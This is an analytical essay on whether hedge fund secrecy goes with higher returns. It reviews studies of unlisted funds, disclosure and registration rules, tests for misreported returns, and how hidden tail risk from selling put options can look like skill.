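The typical listed and unlisted funds had similar raw returns. In the 2023 version, the mean monthly return was 0.55% for unlisted funds and 0.35% for listed ones, but the medians were 0.40% and 0.36%. At the 75th percentile, listed funds returned more, at 2.17% compared with 1.70% for unlisted funds. Swedroe concludes that a fairly small share of unlisted funds produced most of their higher mean return. However, these figures appear to pool the monthly returns of all funds, so it is hard to tell whether the higher mean came from a few outstanding funds, a few outstanding months, or fewer disastrous months.

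The alphas are clearer evidence, and they support Swedroe only in part. Among unlisted funds, the mean alpha before fees was 0.41% a month and the median was 0.21%, so some very strong funds did pull up the average. But the median listed fund had an alpha of −0.03% a month, so the median unlisted fund was still ahead by almost 3 percentage points a year.

Barth and colleagues also checked how much of the 2013–2016 result luck could explain. They simulated an industry in which every fund's true alpha was zero, ranked the simulated funds, and compared them with real funds of the same rank. Unlisted funds beat the simulation from the 30th percentile upward, while listed funds did so only from the 80th. A fund can beat the simulation and still lose money for its clients if luck alone would have produced a bigger loss at that rank. Swedroe notes that alpha was still negative at the 40th percentile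 of unlisted funds, so a client who picked one at random took a substantial risk of doing worse than the benchmark.

Some of the measured alpha may be payment for locking up money. In over 40% of unlisted funds, the most restricted clients could not withdraw within a year, compared with 16% of listed funds. Managers whose clients cannot leave can buy assets that are slow to sell, which usually offer higher returns to compensate. The risk model included a liquidity factor, but it covered only publicly traded securities. Swedroe therefore suspects that some, if not much, of the alpha at these funds is an illiquidity premium, which a patient investor might welcome but which is not evidence of skill.

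Barth and colleagues adjusted for withdrawal limits, and secretive funds still outperformed open ones. But they could only sort funds into broad groups, such as those that lock clients in for at least a year. Funds with one-year and five-year locks would fall into the same group, although the five-year fund could hold assets that are much harder to sell.

Other risks missing from the models could also inflate alpha. *Hedge Fund Performance under Misspecified Models* finds that the standard models produce the same positive alphas as a model that adjusts only for the stock market, which suggests that the standard models miss other risks. But these risks could explain the gap only if unlisted funds were more exposed to them than listed funds. The two groups looked broadly alike on the risks that Barth and colleagues could measure.

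Unlisted funds also took in little new money. Listed funds grew by an average of 3.78% a quarter from client deposits, while unlisted funds shrank by 0.10%. Barth and colleagues suggest that unlisted managers return money or refuse it to keep their funds at an efficient size.

Ardia and Barras (2024), in *Value Creation in the Hedge Fund Industry*, show why this could matter. They write a fund's alpha before fees as

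alpha = *a* − *b* × *w*,

where *w* is the fund's capital, *a* is the alpha on the first dollar and *b* measures how quickly alpha falls as the fund grows. The value that the fund creates is alpha multiplied by capital, or *aw* − *bw*². Using 2,517 funds from four databases over 1994 to 2020, and the latest version of their estimates, from November 2025, they put the average *a* at 12.5% a year. Alpha falls by an average of 1.5 points for each additional $10 million.

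A hypothetical fund with these figures would earn an alpha of 6.5% on $40 million, creating $2.6 million a year. If it doubled in size, its alpha would fall to 0.5% and the value created to $0.4 million. Real funds vary widely and many can handle far more money, but Ardia and Barras estimate that the average fund managed $316 million, about twice its best size of $164 million.

The funds studied all came from commercial databases, so the estimates do not measure unlisted funds directly. But they suggest that a manager who turns money away will tend to have a higher alpha than an equally skilled manager who accepts it. Closing to new money could therefore explain both a fund's high alpha and its absence from databases, since a closed fund has no reason to advertise.

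Ardia and Barras also found that skill is concentrated in a small share of listed funds. The top tenth created at least 40% of all the value, mostly through better information rather than mechanical strategies. These managers evidently profited from private information while reporting their returns to a database. The average fund created $5.7 million a year, but clients received only $0.5 million of it, or 8.8%.

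### Hidden from the public but not from the regulator

The advisers of every unlisted fund in Barth and colleagues' data were registered with the SEC and filed Form PF, which gave the government each fund's returns before and after fees, its borrowing and its largest trading partners. The largest advisers reported every quarter and in more detail. The 63% return is therefore evidence about regulated funds that were closed to the public, not about funds that escaped regulation, which appear in neither Form PF nor Form ADV.

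The unlisted funds also withheld rather little from the public, mainly their monthly returns. A rival who learned that a fund made 1.2% in March could not tell from that alone which securities the manager bought. Many unlisted managers presumably also had to publish their US stock holdings on Form 13F, which is much more useful to anyone trying to copy them. Protecting trading ideas is therefore a weak explanation for why funds that hide their returns would earn more.

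Barth and colleagues instead favour the explanation that managers whose skill is still uncertain list in a database to attract clients, while managers with established reputations can raise money without one. This fits Agarwal and colleagues' finding that managers tend to start reporting after a good run that does not last, since some of the newly listed funds will have been lucky. It also fits clients' stronger response to the performance of listed funds. In the 2021 version of the Form PF paper, a listed fund that moved up ten percentile places in the performance ranking could expect extra deposits worth 1.03% of its assets in the next quarter, compared with 0.18% for an unlisted fund. The unlisted fund's clients had perhaps already formed a view of the manager.

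The manager of an unlisted fund may not be secretive. Barth and colleagues matched individual funds, and managers often run several near-copies of one fund. If a manager reported one copy to a database but not another, the second would count as unlisted. Bridgewater, a very large manager that Brown and colleagues associate with just three main hedge funds, had 51 entities on Form ADV and 29 funds across the commercial databases.

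### Secrecy toward clients

A manager can publish returns in every database and still refuse to tell clients how the fund earned them. *Does Secrecy Signal Skill?* (Kuzmina, Kelly and Gorovyy, 2020) studies this kind of secrecy using private grades for 192 hedge funds. The grades came from one of the largest US funds of hedge funds, which asked not to be named.

Each March, its staff scored every fund from 1 (most open) to 4 (least open) on how freely the manager had shared information in reports, meetings and phone calls over the previous year. A manager who would give the fund's return over the phone as soon as something happened in the market got a 1. Few got a 4. The economists counted only the 1s as transparent and the rest as secretive, which put 82% of their observations in the secretive group. The data run from April 2006 to March 2009 and include funds that closed after doing badly.

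Secretive funds were about $600 million larger on average than transparent ones, and they were more complex and harder to withdraw from. They did not borrow more or hold fewer positions, and the available measures of tail risk showed no clear difference. They were also not more secretive toward the public in every respect. About 32% of them reported to the TASS database, compared with 26% of the transparent funds, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

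The economists compared the two groups in a year when markets rose and in the year of the crash. They reasoned that skilled managers should do better in both years, while managers who take extra risk should gain in the good year and lose in the bad one. They repeated the comparison within 5 broad strategies and then within 37 narrower ones. The table gives the secretive funds' return minus the transparent funds' return, in percentage points a month. The p-value is the chance of finding a gap at least this large if there were no real difference.

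| Funds compared | April 2006 – March 2007 | April 2008 – March 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| All funds | +0.19 (p = 0.14) | −1.00 (p = 0.004) |
| Funds with the same broad strategy | +0.19 (p = 0.16) | −0.81 (p = 0.03) |
| Funds with the same narrow strategy | +0.16 (p = 0.28) | −0.53 (p = 0.096) |

Secretive funds earned slightly more than transparent funds in the rising market, though the difference could be due to chance, and lost about 1 percentage point more per month in the crash. Much of that extra loss came in a single month, October 2008, when secretive funds lost 6.7% and transparent funds lost 2.2%.

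The crash result weakened when funds were matched by narrow strategy. The gap shrank by almost half, and the p-value rose to 9.6%, above the usual 5% cutoff. Also adjusting for size, borrowing, illiquidity and other features raised it to 10.9%, above even a lenient 10% cutoff. Kuzmina and colleagues point out that the matching leaves few funds in each comparison, which makes any real difference harder to detect. But the smaller gap also suggests that some secretive funds did badly because of what they traded.

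An appendix complicates the result for the rising market. When the economists separated the most secretive funds from the moderately secretive ones, the most secretive beat transparent funds by 0.39 points a month, with a p-value of about 1%. When they matched funds by narrow strategy, the lead fell to 0.31 points and was no longer statistically significant. The higher return in the good year could reflect skill or greater risk-taking.

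Even at face value, the main estimates don't show that secretive funds earn less in the long run. A fund that gains 0.19 points a month in ordinary years and loses 1.00 in crash years falls behind only if more than about one year in six is a crash year, and crashes like that of 2008 are rarer than that. The better reading is that secretive managers took a risk that the standard measures missed and clients could not easily see. Kuzmina and colleagues acknowledge that these managers may have manipulated their returns and been unable to keep it up during the crash.

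The timing of the grades may also have biased them, because the staff scored the crash year in March 2009, after the losses. Managers who had lost money may have stopped answering questions, or the staff may have judged them more harshly. Kuzmina and colleagues found that only seven funds had switched from transparent to secretive, and that excluding those funds made little difference after adjustment for funds' other features.

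However, the grades from March 2007 did not reliably predict returns in the crash year. Depending on the matching, funds that had been secretive in 2007 did between 0.10 points a month worse and 0.73 points better than open ones, and none of these differences was significant. Investors would not clearly have gained by either avoiding or seeking out secretive managers before the crisis.

One investor gave all the grades, over three years that included one boom and one crash. That investor had also selected the funds, and may have turned away the worst secretive managers. Kuzmina and colleagues point out that a large fund of funds could copy a good strategy, so managers with the best ideas had a strong reason to hide them from this client. If secrecy toward clients protected valuable ideas, these data should have been a good place to see the effect.

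Another measure of openness to clients produced a similar result. Aggarwal and Jorion looked at whether managers would offer a separate account, in which the client can see the investments. They found that the more transparent funds did not seem to do worse and may have done better, as cited in Gervais and Strobl (2013), *Transparency and Talent Allocation in Money Management*. The strongest evidence for secrecy concerns secrecy toward rivals rather than clients. *Uncovering Hedge Fund Skill from the Portfolio Holdings They Hide* reports that stocks managers kept off the public Form 13F did well for up to a year.

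### Why the best and worst managers might both choose opacity

Gervais and Strobl offer a theory in which secretive funds attract both the best and the worst managers. In their model, managers have high, medium or low skill, which they know but investors do not. Before opening a fund, each manager chooses how transparent to make it.

Transparency helps investors identify low-skill managers before investing, but it does not help them tell medium skill from high. It also requires managers to spend time producing information, may limit what the fund can buy, and risks revealing its strategy.

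Suppose a high-skill manager beats the market by 10 points every year. A medium-skill manager beats it by 4 points on average. A low-skill manager matches it on average, but has a one-in-four chance of a 10-point year. If opaque funds contain three low-skill managers for every high-skill one, investors will at first expect them to beat the market by 10/4 = 2.5 points. After one year, an average of 0.75 of the three low-skill managers will have matched the high-skill manager's result. Investors will then expect 10/1.75 = 5.7 points from each fund that beat the market by 10, and 8.4 points from each that does so again.

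The high-skill manager can afford to wait for this to happen. In the model, investors keep adding money until the expected return, *E*, only just covers the manager's fee and the fund's running costs. If the fee is *f* per dollar, and running costs per dollar are *k* times the size of the fund, investors put in (*E* − *f*)/*k*. The manager collects *f*(*E* − *f*)/*k*, which is largest when the fee is half the expected return, and so earns

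*E*² / 4*k*.

The manager's pay depends on the square of the expected return, so it rises about elevenfold when the expected return rises from 2.5 points to 8.4. Transparency would raise *k* and reduce the manager's pay in every one of those years, only to show something that will be clear from the returns anyway.

The medium-skill manager, by contrast, does better to pay for transparency and have investors expect 4 points from the start. In an opaque fund, this manager's first ordinary year would show that the fund is not one of the best, and investors would assume that it is one of the worst. Low-skill managers choose opacity and hope for a lucky run, because investors in a transparent fund would probably detect their low skill.

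The model can explain why Aiken and colleagues' results conflict with those from Form PF, since a sample of secretive funds could contain mostly excellent managers or mostly poor ones. It also implies that the average return of secretive funds is weak evidence of how secrecy affects a given manager. In the example, secrecy saves managers some costs but does not make them more skilled. Opaque funds initially have a lower average return than transparent ones, but would have a higher one if high-skill managers were more common.

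Gervais and Strobl apply the model by treating hedge funds as the opaque choice and mutual funds as the transparent one. They predict that alphas will vary more among hedge funds. They also predict that hedge fund clients will react more strongly to past returns, because they have less other information.

Within the hedge fund industry, however, clients respond less to returns at secretive funds than at transparent ones. In the rising market, Kuzmina and colleagues found that an extra percentage point of return brought in new money worth 1.4% of assets at transparent funds and 0.8% at secretive ones. Barth and colleagues found an even larger difference between listed and unlisted funds. Neither finding directly tests the model's prediction, which is about how hedge funds differ from mutual funds. But both suggest that clients of secretive funds learn from returns more slowly than the model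 assumes, either because they already know the manager or because returns are hard to interpret when they can't see what the fund is doing.

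## What happens to returns when disclosure becomes mandatory?

A disclosure rule takes away much of managers' choice about how much to reveal, so its effects are better evidence about secrecy than a comparison of secretive funds with open ones. Economists usually study such rules using difference-in-differences. Suppose a rule forces one group of funds to disclose, and their average return falls from 9% a year to 6%, while the average return of similar funds outside the rule falls from 8% to 7%. The first group lost three percentage points and the second lost one, so the estimated effect of the rule is a loss of two points. This estimate is right only if both groups' returns would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

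*The Impact of Regulatory Change on Hedge Fund Performance* (Yang, 2023) reports that the economists Frumkin and Vandegrift compared hedge fund returns before and during the SEC's short-lived registration rule and concluded that registration raised returns by 11.6%. Such a simple comparison can mislead, because a good period for hedge funds could have produced the same result.

### When managers must publish their holdings

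*The Impact of Portfolio Disclosure on Hedge Fund Performance, Fees and Flows* (Shi, 2011) found that funds' performance fell by about 4% a year after their management firms crossed the $100 million threshold and had to start listing their stock holdings on the public Form 13F. The published version, *The impact of portfolio disclosure on hedge fund performance* (Shi, 2017), used difference-in-differences and found a smaller fall of 2.7 percentage points a year, according to *Does Portfolio Disclosure Make Money Smarter?* (Kang, Sinclair and Xeno, 2023).

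Two patterns in the data suggest that rivals copied the funds' trades. After a fund began to disclose, its returns moved more closely with those of other funds in the same style, as they would if rivals had bought the same stocks. The fall in returns was also concentrated in funds that disclosed a larger share of their assets or held stocks that are hard to trade. A manager who needs months to build a stake in a thinly traded company has the most to lose from disclosing it before it is complete.

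The main difficulty in attributing the fall to disclosure is that firms usually cross the threshold by growing. A firm grows after good results, which tend not to last, and a larger fund has a harder time finding good investments. Ardia and Barras estimate that an average fund that grew by $18 million would lose 2.7 points of alpha from its size alone. Shi tested both explanations and concluded that they could not fully account for the fall, but they may still explain part of it. The threshold applies to the whole management firm, so a fund may have to disclose because a sister fund grew, which makes it easier to separate the effect of disclosure from that of size. Backfill could also exaggerate the fall, since returns from before a firm's first filing are older and so more likely to be backfilled.

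Kang and colleagues cite an estimate by Cao and colleagues (2018) that a single copycat lowers the copied fund's returns by 2.56 points a year. That is close to Shi's 2.7 points, but Shi's figure is an average over all new filers. If only some of them attracted a copycat, this kind of copying would explain only part of the fall in returns.

Disclosure may also help clients choose between funds, which a study of each fund's own returns would miss. Kang and colleagues sorted hedge funds by how much new money they attracted and then followed their returns. Among funds whose firms filed Form 13F, those that attracted the most money later beat those that attracted the least. Among funds whose firms did not file, those that attracted the most did slightly worse than those that attracted the least, though the difference could be due to chance. The return gap between the two groups was 3.5 percentage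 points a year larger among filers.

The same researchers then studied 633 firms that began filing, and found that where clients put their money predicted future returns better afterward. The improvement came mainly from funds whose filings were most informative, such as a firm's only fund, and from funds whose filings people downloaded more often. It did not appear among funds of hedge funds, which hold no stocks of the kind the form covers. So clients of a given fund may lose from disclosure while clients choosing among funds gain from it. The net effect is hard to calculate because the loss is a fall in a fund's return and the gain is an improvement in where people put their money.

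### Holdings that managers keep confidential

Some holdings stay off the public form for a time at the manager's request, so researchers can compare hidden holdings with disclosed ones. As Yang recounts, Aragon, Hertzel and Shi (2013) found that confidential holdings earned significantly positive abnormal returns while they stayed hidden, but holdings disclosed on time under the same rules did not. *Uncovering Hedge Fund Skill from the Portfolio Holdings They Hide* found an advantage lasting up to a year. It also reports that the hidden stocks were disproportionately tied to events where private information is valuable, and that managers took longer to build these positions. Managers with large, risky portfolios and unconventional strategies asked for secrecy most often.

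These results show that managers can tell which of their holdings are worth hiding, but not that disclosure would have eliminated the profit. If a manager expects a merger to raise a stock's price, disclosing the holding won't stop the merger. Copycats who push up the price reduce the profit only on shares the manager has not yet bought, and they may increase it on shares the manager already owns.

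Shi's estimate measures the cost of a rule that gives every manager 45 days to disclose, and some managers much longer for their most sensitive positions. A rule that required them to publish everything immediately could cost considerably more.

### What registration did to returns

Registration with the SEC reveals much less. Dimmock and Gerken (2013) point out in *Mandatory Registration and Return Misreporting by Hedge Funds* that the 2004 rule neither required managers to disclose their holdings nor restricted how they traded. The Dodd-Frank Act required more disclosure, but the most sensitive information went on the confidential Form PF. If returns still fell, copying by rivals would be an unlikely cause.

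Restrepo found that clients' returns after fees fell at funds that registered because of Dodd-Frank, relative to funds that were already registered or stayed largely unregulated. The decline began immediately after the law took effect. Risk did not change significantly, so clients did not get safer funds in exchange for lower returns. Dimmock and Gerken likewise found no systematic change in funds' risk exposures after the 2004 rule. Managers closed some funds and launched fewer new ones after Dodd-Frank, but total assets under management did not fall.

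An earlier study, *Did the Dodd-Frank Act Impact Hedge Fund Performance?* by Kaal, Luppi and Paterlini, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It compared funds just above and just below $150 million in assets, the level at which registration became mandatory. In March 2012, the month of the deadline, funds just above the line earned 1.1 percentage points more than funds just below it. From April to October there was no significant difference.

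The March result is weak evidence that registration helped, even briefly. The registration deadline was 30 March, so managers had earned nearly all of that month's returns before it. March was also one of eight monthly estimates the researchers reported, and its p-value was 0.015. If registration had no effect and the months were independent, the chance of at least one p-value that low among the eight would be about 11%.

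The number of funds also jumped at the $150 million line. Kaal and colleagues treat the jump as further support for their result, but economists normally see such a jump as a reason to doubt the comparison, which assumes that funds fall on either side of the line more or less by chance. If some managers adjusted their funds' size to avoid registering, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

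Kaal's *Private fund Performance After the Dodd-Frank Act*, which covers a longer period (2010 to 2014) and 887 funds, reports a negative effect instead, though it was not statistically significant and faded after the deadline. Kaal says this supports the industry's complaint, but a statistically insignificant estimate is not enough to support it.

### Knowing which funds the rule affected

Restrepo attributes the disagreement partly to data. To measure the effect of registration, a researcher has to know which funds registered because of the law. The best source is advisers' past Form ADV filings, but the SEC used to refuse requests for them. Honigsberg obtained them after a long appeal, and the SEC now publishes them.

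Kaal and colleagues had to guess each fund's registration status from its reported assets, which can misclassify funds in two ways. The $150 million limit applies to everything an adviser manages, so an adviser with three $60 million funds had to register even though each fund looked exempt. Many large advisers had also registered years earlier, so the deadline did not change their status.

The second error can hide a large effect. Honigsberg's Dodd-Frank sample contains 112 funds that registered because of the law and 569 that were already registered. If registration had cut the returns of the 112 by three points a year and left the others unchanged, a researcher who treated all 681 as newly registered would find an average fall of only half a point, which could easily be missed among ordinary swings in returns.

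Even with filing records, a study that uses funds registered before Dodd-Frank as its comparison group measures the effect of registering but little of the effect of Form PF. Those funds also had to start filing Form PF if their advisers were large enough, so any effect the form had on both groups cancels out.

*Dodd-Franking the Hedge Funds* (Cumming, Dai and Johan, 2020) avoided the problem of status by comparing US funds with foreign ones. After Dodd-Frank took effect, US funds had lower alphas relative to foreign funds, and the evidence on risk was mixed. This conclusion agrees with Restrepo's, but the design is less convincing. It counts funds that had registered long before as affected by the change, and anything else that made US funds fall behind after 2012 would look like an effect of the law. European funds are also an awkward comparison group because they came under new rules in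 2013.

### The European rules

Those rules were the Alternative Investment Fund Managers Directive (AIFMD), which covers managers of hedge, private equity and similar funds in the European Union. Managers must obtain authorisation, hold a minimum amount of capital and appoint a depositary, an outside firm that safeguards the assets. They must also arrange independent valuations and give investors an audited annual report on request. Many small managers are exempt from most of these requirements.

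Yang excluded US funds and used monthly returns to estimate each remaining fund's alpha over two-year periods. After the directive, EU funds too large for the exemption lost 0.21 points of alpha a month, or about 2.5 points a year, relative to non-EU funds above the same size limit. But within the EU, funds subject to the full rules lost only 0.10 points a month relative to exempt ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

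Yang then combined the comparisons in a triple difference to test whether large funds fell behind small ones by more in the EU than elsewhere. The estimated effect is −0.24 points a month, which is statistically significant. However, over half of it comes from funds outside the EU, where large funds gained 0.14 points on small ones. The method assumes that large EU funds would have made the same gain without the directive. If they would not have, the effect shrinks to −0.10 points, which is not statistically significant.

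Even the larger estimate would not isolate the effect of transparency, because the directive introduced many other duties at the same time. This problem is greater with UCITS, the EU's rules for funds that can be sold to the general public. Some hedge fund managers run UCITS versions of their strategies. In *The Effect of Regulatory Constraints on Fund Performance*, Joenväärä and Kosowski (2021) matched these funds with conventional hedge funds and found that the UCITS funds' risk-adjusted returns were between 1.06 and 4.05 percentage points a year lower.

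UCITS funds disclose more, but the rules also limit which assets they may buy, how concentrated they may be and how they may sell short. Joenväärä and Kosowski think these limits probably explain the gap. They also found that firms with poor past performance and departing clients were more likely to launch UCITS funds, although their results held up after they adjusted for differences between firms and managers. The gap is therefore probably due mostly to restrictions on trading, not to transparency.

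### Testing whether reported returns are honest

All of these studies use the returns that managers report. If a rule stopped managers from inflating those returns, performance would appear to fall even though clients had lost no money. To find out whether this happened, researchers need a way to detect false returns without seeing the true ones.

One test for misreporting is whether a fund reports too few small losses. Clients like funds that rarely have a losing month, so a manager with some freedom over valuations has a reason to turn a 0.2% loss into a 0.1% gain. Honigsberg sorted each fund's monthly returns over 30 months into half-point ranges around zero. If a fund reports honestly, the number of months with a loss of up to half a point should be close to the average number in the two neighbouring ranges. A fund with four months between −1% and −0.5%, none between −0.5% and zero, and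 four between zero and 0.5% would fail. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, reported only 16 losing months in 215.

A second test checks for unusually high December returns. Managers may hold back some gains during the year and report them in December, when their performance fees are calculated and most audits take place. Dimmock and Gerken used versions of both tests and added two that check for unusually weak correlation with the markets or with similar funds, which is common when returns are smoothed or invented.

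Honest funds can fail these tests too. Before the 2004 rule, 53.4% of the funds that were about to register failed at least one of Dimmock and Gerken's tests, and it is implausible that half of them were fraudulent. The tests are still useful because the share of honest funds that fail by chance should not suddenly change when one group has to register and another does not. Counting detected frauds would be a worse measure, because inspectors find more frauds when they inspect more funds.

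The table shows how many of the two tests the average fund in Honigsberg's data failed in the 30 months before and after each change in the law.

| Change | Funds | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC requires registration (2004) | Newly registered | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| | Already registered | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Court strikes down the rule (2006) | Withdrew from registration | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| | Registered under the rule and stayed | 0.10 | 0.03 |
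| | Registered before the rule | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Dodd-Frank rules (2011) | Newly registered | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| | Exempt, disclosure only | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| | Already registered | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The 2011 change gives the clearest result. Suspicious patterns fell by two-thirds at newly registered funds and rose slightly at funds already registered. In 2004, most of the difference between the two groups came from a rise at the already registered funds. Honigsberg found the same rise among foreign funds with no connection to US regulation, which suggests that market conditions caused it and that the newly registered funds would have had the same rise if they had not registered.

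The evidence from 2006 is weaker. Funds that withdrew improved less than other funds, but they did not fail more tests than before, and the difference disappeared when Honigsberg matched them with similar funds. They had also chosen to withdraw, so they may have differed from the funds that stayed.

Dimmock and Gerken studied more funds and found a similar pattern in all three periods. After the 2004 rule, the share of newly registered funds failing at least one test fell by 7.3 percentage points relative to funds already registered. It rose at funds that deregistered after the court ruling, and fell again when Dodd-Frank required them to re-register. The published version, *Regulatory oversight and return misreporting by hedge funds*, reports no change among foreign funds that were exempt from the 2004 rule. The two teams used overlapping data and similar tests, so their findings are not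 fully independent. But an unrelated trend could explain them only if it had reversed direction twice, each time when the registration requirement changed.

### Disclosure without inspections

The inspections and compliance duties that came with registration could also have made managers more honest. Exempt reporting advisers, most of which managed less than $150 million in private funds, had to make disclosures but were not subject to the compliance duties or routine inspections.

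Their suspicious patterns fell from 0.46 failed tests per fund to 0.12, at least as large a fall as that of fully registered funds. Honigsberg also compared US advisers just below $150 million with those just above it and found no significant difference, but with only 49 funds, the comparison could have missed a moderate one. The fall relative to funds already registered is much more certain and is good evidence that public disclosure can improve reporting with little help from inspectors.

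Form ADV does not require funds to report returns, but they must report whether they have an independent auditor and who it is. Honigsberg attributes the form's effect to this requirement. Managers may have been embarrassed to give a poor answer in public. After Dodd-Frank, 17% of the newly registered funds that already had an auditor switched, all to one of the four largest accounting firms. None of the comparison funds switched. Among funds with no auditor, the newly registered ones were 13 percentage points more likely to hire one, after adjusting for other differences. Funds that hired an auditor had the largest fall in suspicious patterns and also attracted more money from clients.

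Eleven of the 24 newly registered funds that hired an auditor after Dodd-Frank had little choice, because registered advisers who control their clients' assets must arrange an audit or a surprise inspection.

Inspections probably also helped reduce misreporting. Dimmock and Gerken found that misreporting fell more at funds close to an SEC regional office and at those whose office had more experience with hedge funds. The fall was also larger at funds whose assets were hard to value. In the year after the 2004 rule, the SEC examined 321 hedge fund advisers, found deficiencies at 294 and uncovered 23 frauds.

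### Lost secrets, compliance costs and inflated figures

Suppose a fund's reported return falls by two percentage points after a disclosure rule takes effect. Rivals copying its trades might account for 1.2 points of the fall and compliance costs for 0.1. The other 0.7 might be return that the manager used to report but never earned. Clients would then be worse off by only 1.3 points, so opponents of the rule who quoted the full two would overstate its cost by about half.

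No study has divided a measured fall in this way. The three causes should leave different traces, though.

| Cause | Funds most affected | Likely timing | Do clients really earn less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost trade secrets | Those that reveal large, slowly built positions | Lasts as long as the disclosure | Yes |
| Compliance cost | Small ones | Highest at the start | Only if the manager passes it on |
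| End of inflated returns | Those with hard-to-value assets and weak auditing | Mostly a single correction | No |

Compliance cost is the easiest to measure. When the SEC wrote the Dodd-Frank rules, it expected registration to cost an adviser $25,000 to $65,000 a year, while some advisers predicted hundreds of thousands. *The Cost of Private Fund Regulation* (Bates, 2023) estimated the cost from the unusually large number of advisers who kept their assets just below $150 million, giving up fees on additional money to avoid registering. The estimated average was $54,000 a year for small advisers, and about $30,000 for those who ran only hedge funds.

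For an adviser with $150 million, $30,000 is 0.02% of assets. Even $400,000, the highest analysts' estimate that Kaal and colleagues cite, would be less than 0.3%. Direct costs are therefore much too small to explain a fall of two or three percentage points, even if clients paid all of them.

Mandatory disclosure could lower returns more by distracting managers than through its direct costs. Restrepo concludes that direct costs explain only part of the fall in returns after Dodd-Frank, and that the rest seems to come from managers spending less time on investing, from changes in how they valued assets, or from both. Kaal doubts that disclosure takes managers' time away from investing, because compliance staff usually handle it separately from the people who invest.

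Bates's evidence also suggests that distraction was a minor problem, at least for small advisers. If registration cut the true return on $150 million by one percentage point, a manager who takes a fifth of the profits would lose $300,000 a year. That is ten times the cost Bates inferred for hedge fund advisers. Managers who expected such a loss should have tried much harder to stay below the threshold. This argument assumes that Bates's model is right and that managers foresaw the loss, and it does not cover larger firms.

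Bates also compared hedge funds' returns before and after their advisers moved between exempt and registered status, and found little sign that clients earned less under registration. This seems to contradict Restrepo, but exempt advisers already had to file parts of Form ADV, and their reporting had improved about as much as that of registered advisers. An adviser who moved from exempt to registered status took on inspections and compliance duties but had probably already stopped most of the misreporting. Many of Restrepo's funds went through all of these changes at once. Both results would make sense if much of the fall in reported returns after Dodd-Frank came from more honest reporting. The results could also differ because the two studies cover different funds and periods.

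The misreporting tests cannot show whether a fall in returns after disclosure comes from more honest reporting, because they mostly detect smoothing. A manager who turns a small loss into a small gain usually has to report a lower return later, and one who saves gains for December reports less in other months. Dimmock and Gerken observed that funds failing their tests differed from others mainly in how tightly their returns clustered, and much less in their average return. Smoothing still harms clients who join when assets are overvalued, but ending it would not lower a fund's long-run return.

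Correcting inflated valuations could lower the average reported return, though mostly as a one-time drop. Dimmock and Gerken cite research by Cici, Kempf and Puetz, who compared the stock prices in hedge funds' Form 13F filings with market prices. A quarter of the funds had significant discrepancies, and those funds overvalued their holdings by an average of 2.5% of fund value. If every fund in a similar industry corrected its prices in the same year, the average reported return would drop by about 0.6 percentage points that year and then recover.

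For Form 13F, lost secrecy remains the best explanation of the fall in returns that Shi measured, because filing the form costs little and does not bring an audit or inspection. But some of the evidence could also reflect changes in how managers report returns. Funds with illiquid stocks are easier to copy, but their managers also have more freedom over valuations. Returns that move more closely with those of similar funds suggest copying, but they would also result if a manager stopped smoothing reported returns. The larger fall among funds that disclosed more of their assets is harder to explain without copying.

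To separate the causes properly, researchers would need to compare what each fund's investments actually earned with what its manager reported, both before and after a rule took effect. Regulators now collect some of this information on Form PF. But the form did not exist before Dodd-Frank, so it contains no record of how the newly registered funds performed before they registered.

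## How can hidden tail risk look like skill?

A manager can report every return honestly and still mislead clients, because a short record may contain none of the fund's worst losses. The simplest way to build such a record is to sell insurance against a market crash.

The usual contract is a put option, which gives its buyer the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, called the strike, until a set date. Someone who owns stocks might pay a small premium for the right to sell them at 7% below today's price. If the stocks stay above the strike, the option expires worthless and the option's seller keeps the premium. If the market crashes, the option's seller must pay the difference between the strike and the lower market price.

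Suppose that a fund selling these options beats safe government bills by about 5 points a year for ten years, with a standard deviation of 2%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a Sharpe ratio of 2.5. In the eleventh year the market crashes and the fund loses 50%. The average excess return drops to

(10 × 5% − 50%) / 11 = 0,

the standard deviation rises to about 16%, and the Sharpe ratio is now zero. A client who invested at the start has about 19% less than someone who held government bills. A client who joined for the tenth year, impressed by the first nine, is down by almost half.

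The fund was as risky in its first year as in its eleventh, and the premiums were payment for that risk. But average return, volatility and the Sharpe ratio are calculated from past returns, so all three look excellent until the loss occurs.

Another flaw of the Sharpe ratio is that a large gain raises the standard deviation just as a large loss does. A fund with annual excess returns of 4, 6, 4 and 30% has a ratio of 1.0. If the last return had been 8%, the ratio would have been 3.3, although clients would have earned much less. A manager can therefore improve the ratio by selling the chance of a very good year. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) works out which combinations of options raise it the most.

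### Capital Decimation Partners

Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, invented a fund called Capital Decimation Partners and used real market prices to calculate what it would have earned from January 1992 to December 1999. Each month the fund sold S&P 500 put options with up to three months to run and strikes about 7% below the market.

| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
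| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Monthly standard deviation | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Losing months, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |

The fund lost 18.3% in August 1998 and 16.2% in September, after Russia defaulted on its debt. It then gained 27.0% in October and 22.8% in November, and finished the year up 87.3%. Clients could easily have taken the recovery as further proof of the manager's skill.

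Lo's figures for the first trade show how much risk the fund was taking. In December 1991, with $10 million of capital and the index at 387, it sold options on 230,000 units of the index at a strike of 360, for $4.625 each. It had therefore insured about $83 million of stocks and received $1.06 million. By mid-January the index had risen to 419 and the options were worth only $1.125 each, so the fund recorded a profit of $805,000, or 8.1%. The same figures imply these results if the fund had held the position until the options expired in March:

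| Fall in the index by March 1992 | Profit or loss | Share of capital |
|---|---|---|
| None | +$1.1 million | +11% |
| 5% | +$1.1 million | +11% |
| 10% | −$1.6 million | −16% |
| 15% | −$6.1 million | −61% |
| 20% | −$10.5 million | −105% |

US stocks fell by about 17% in October 2008 alone. The fund did well in the 1990s because nothing that bad happened then.

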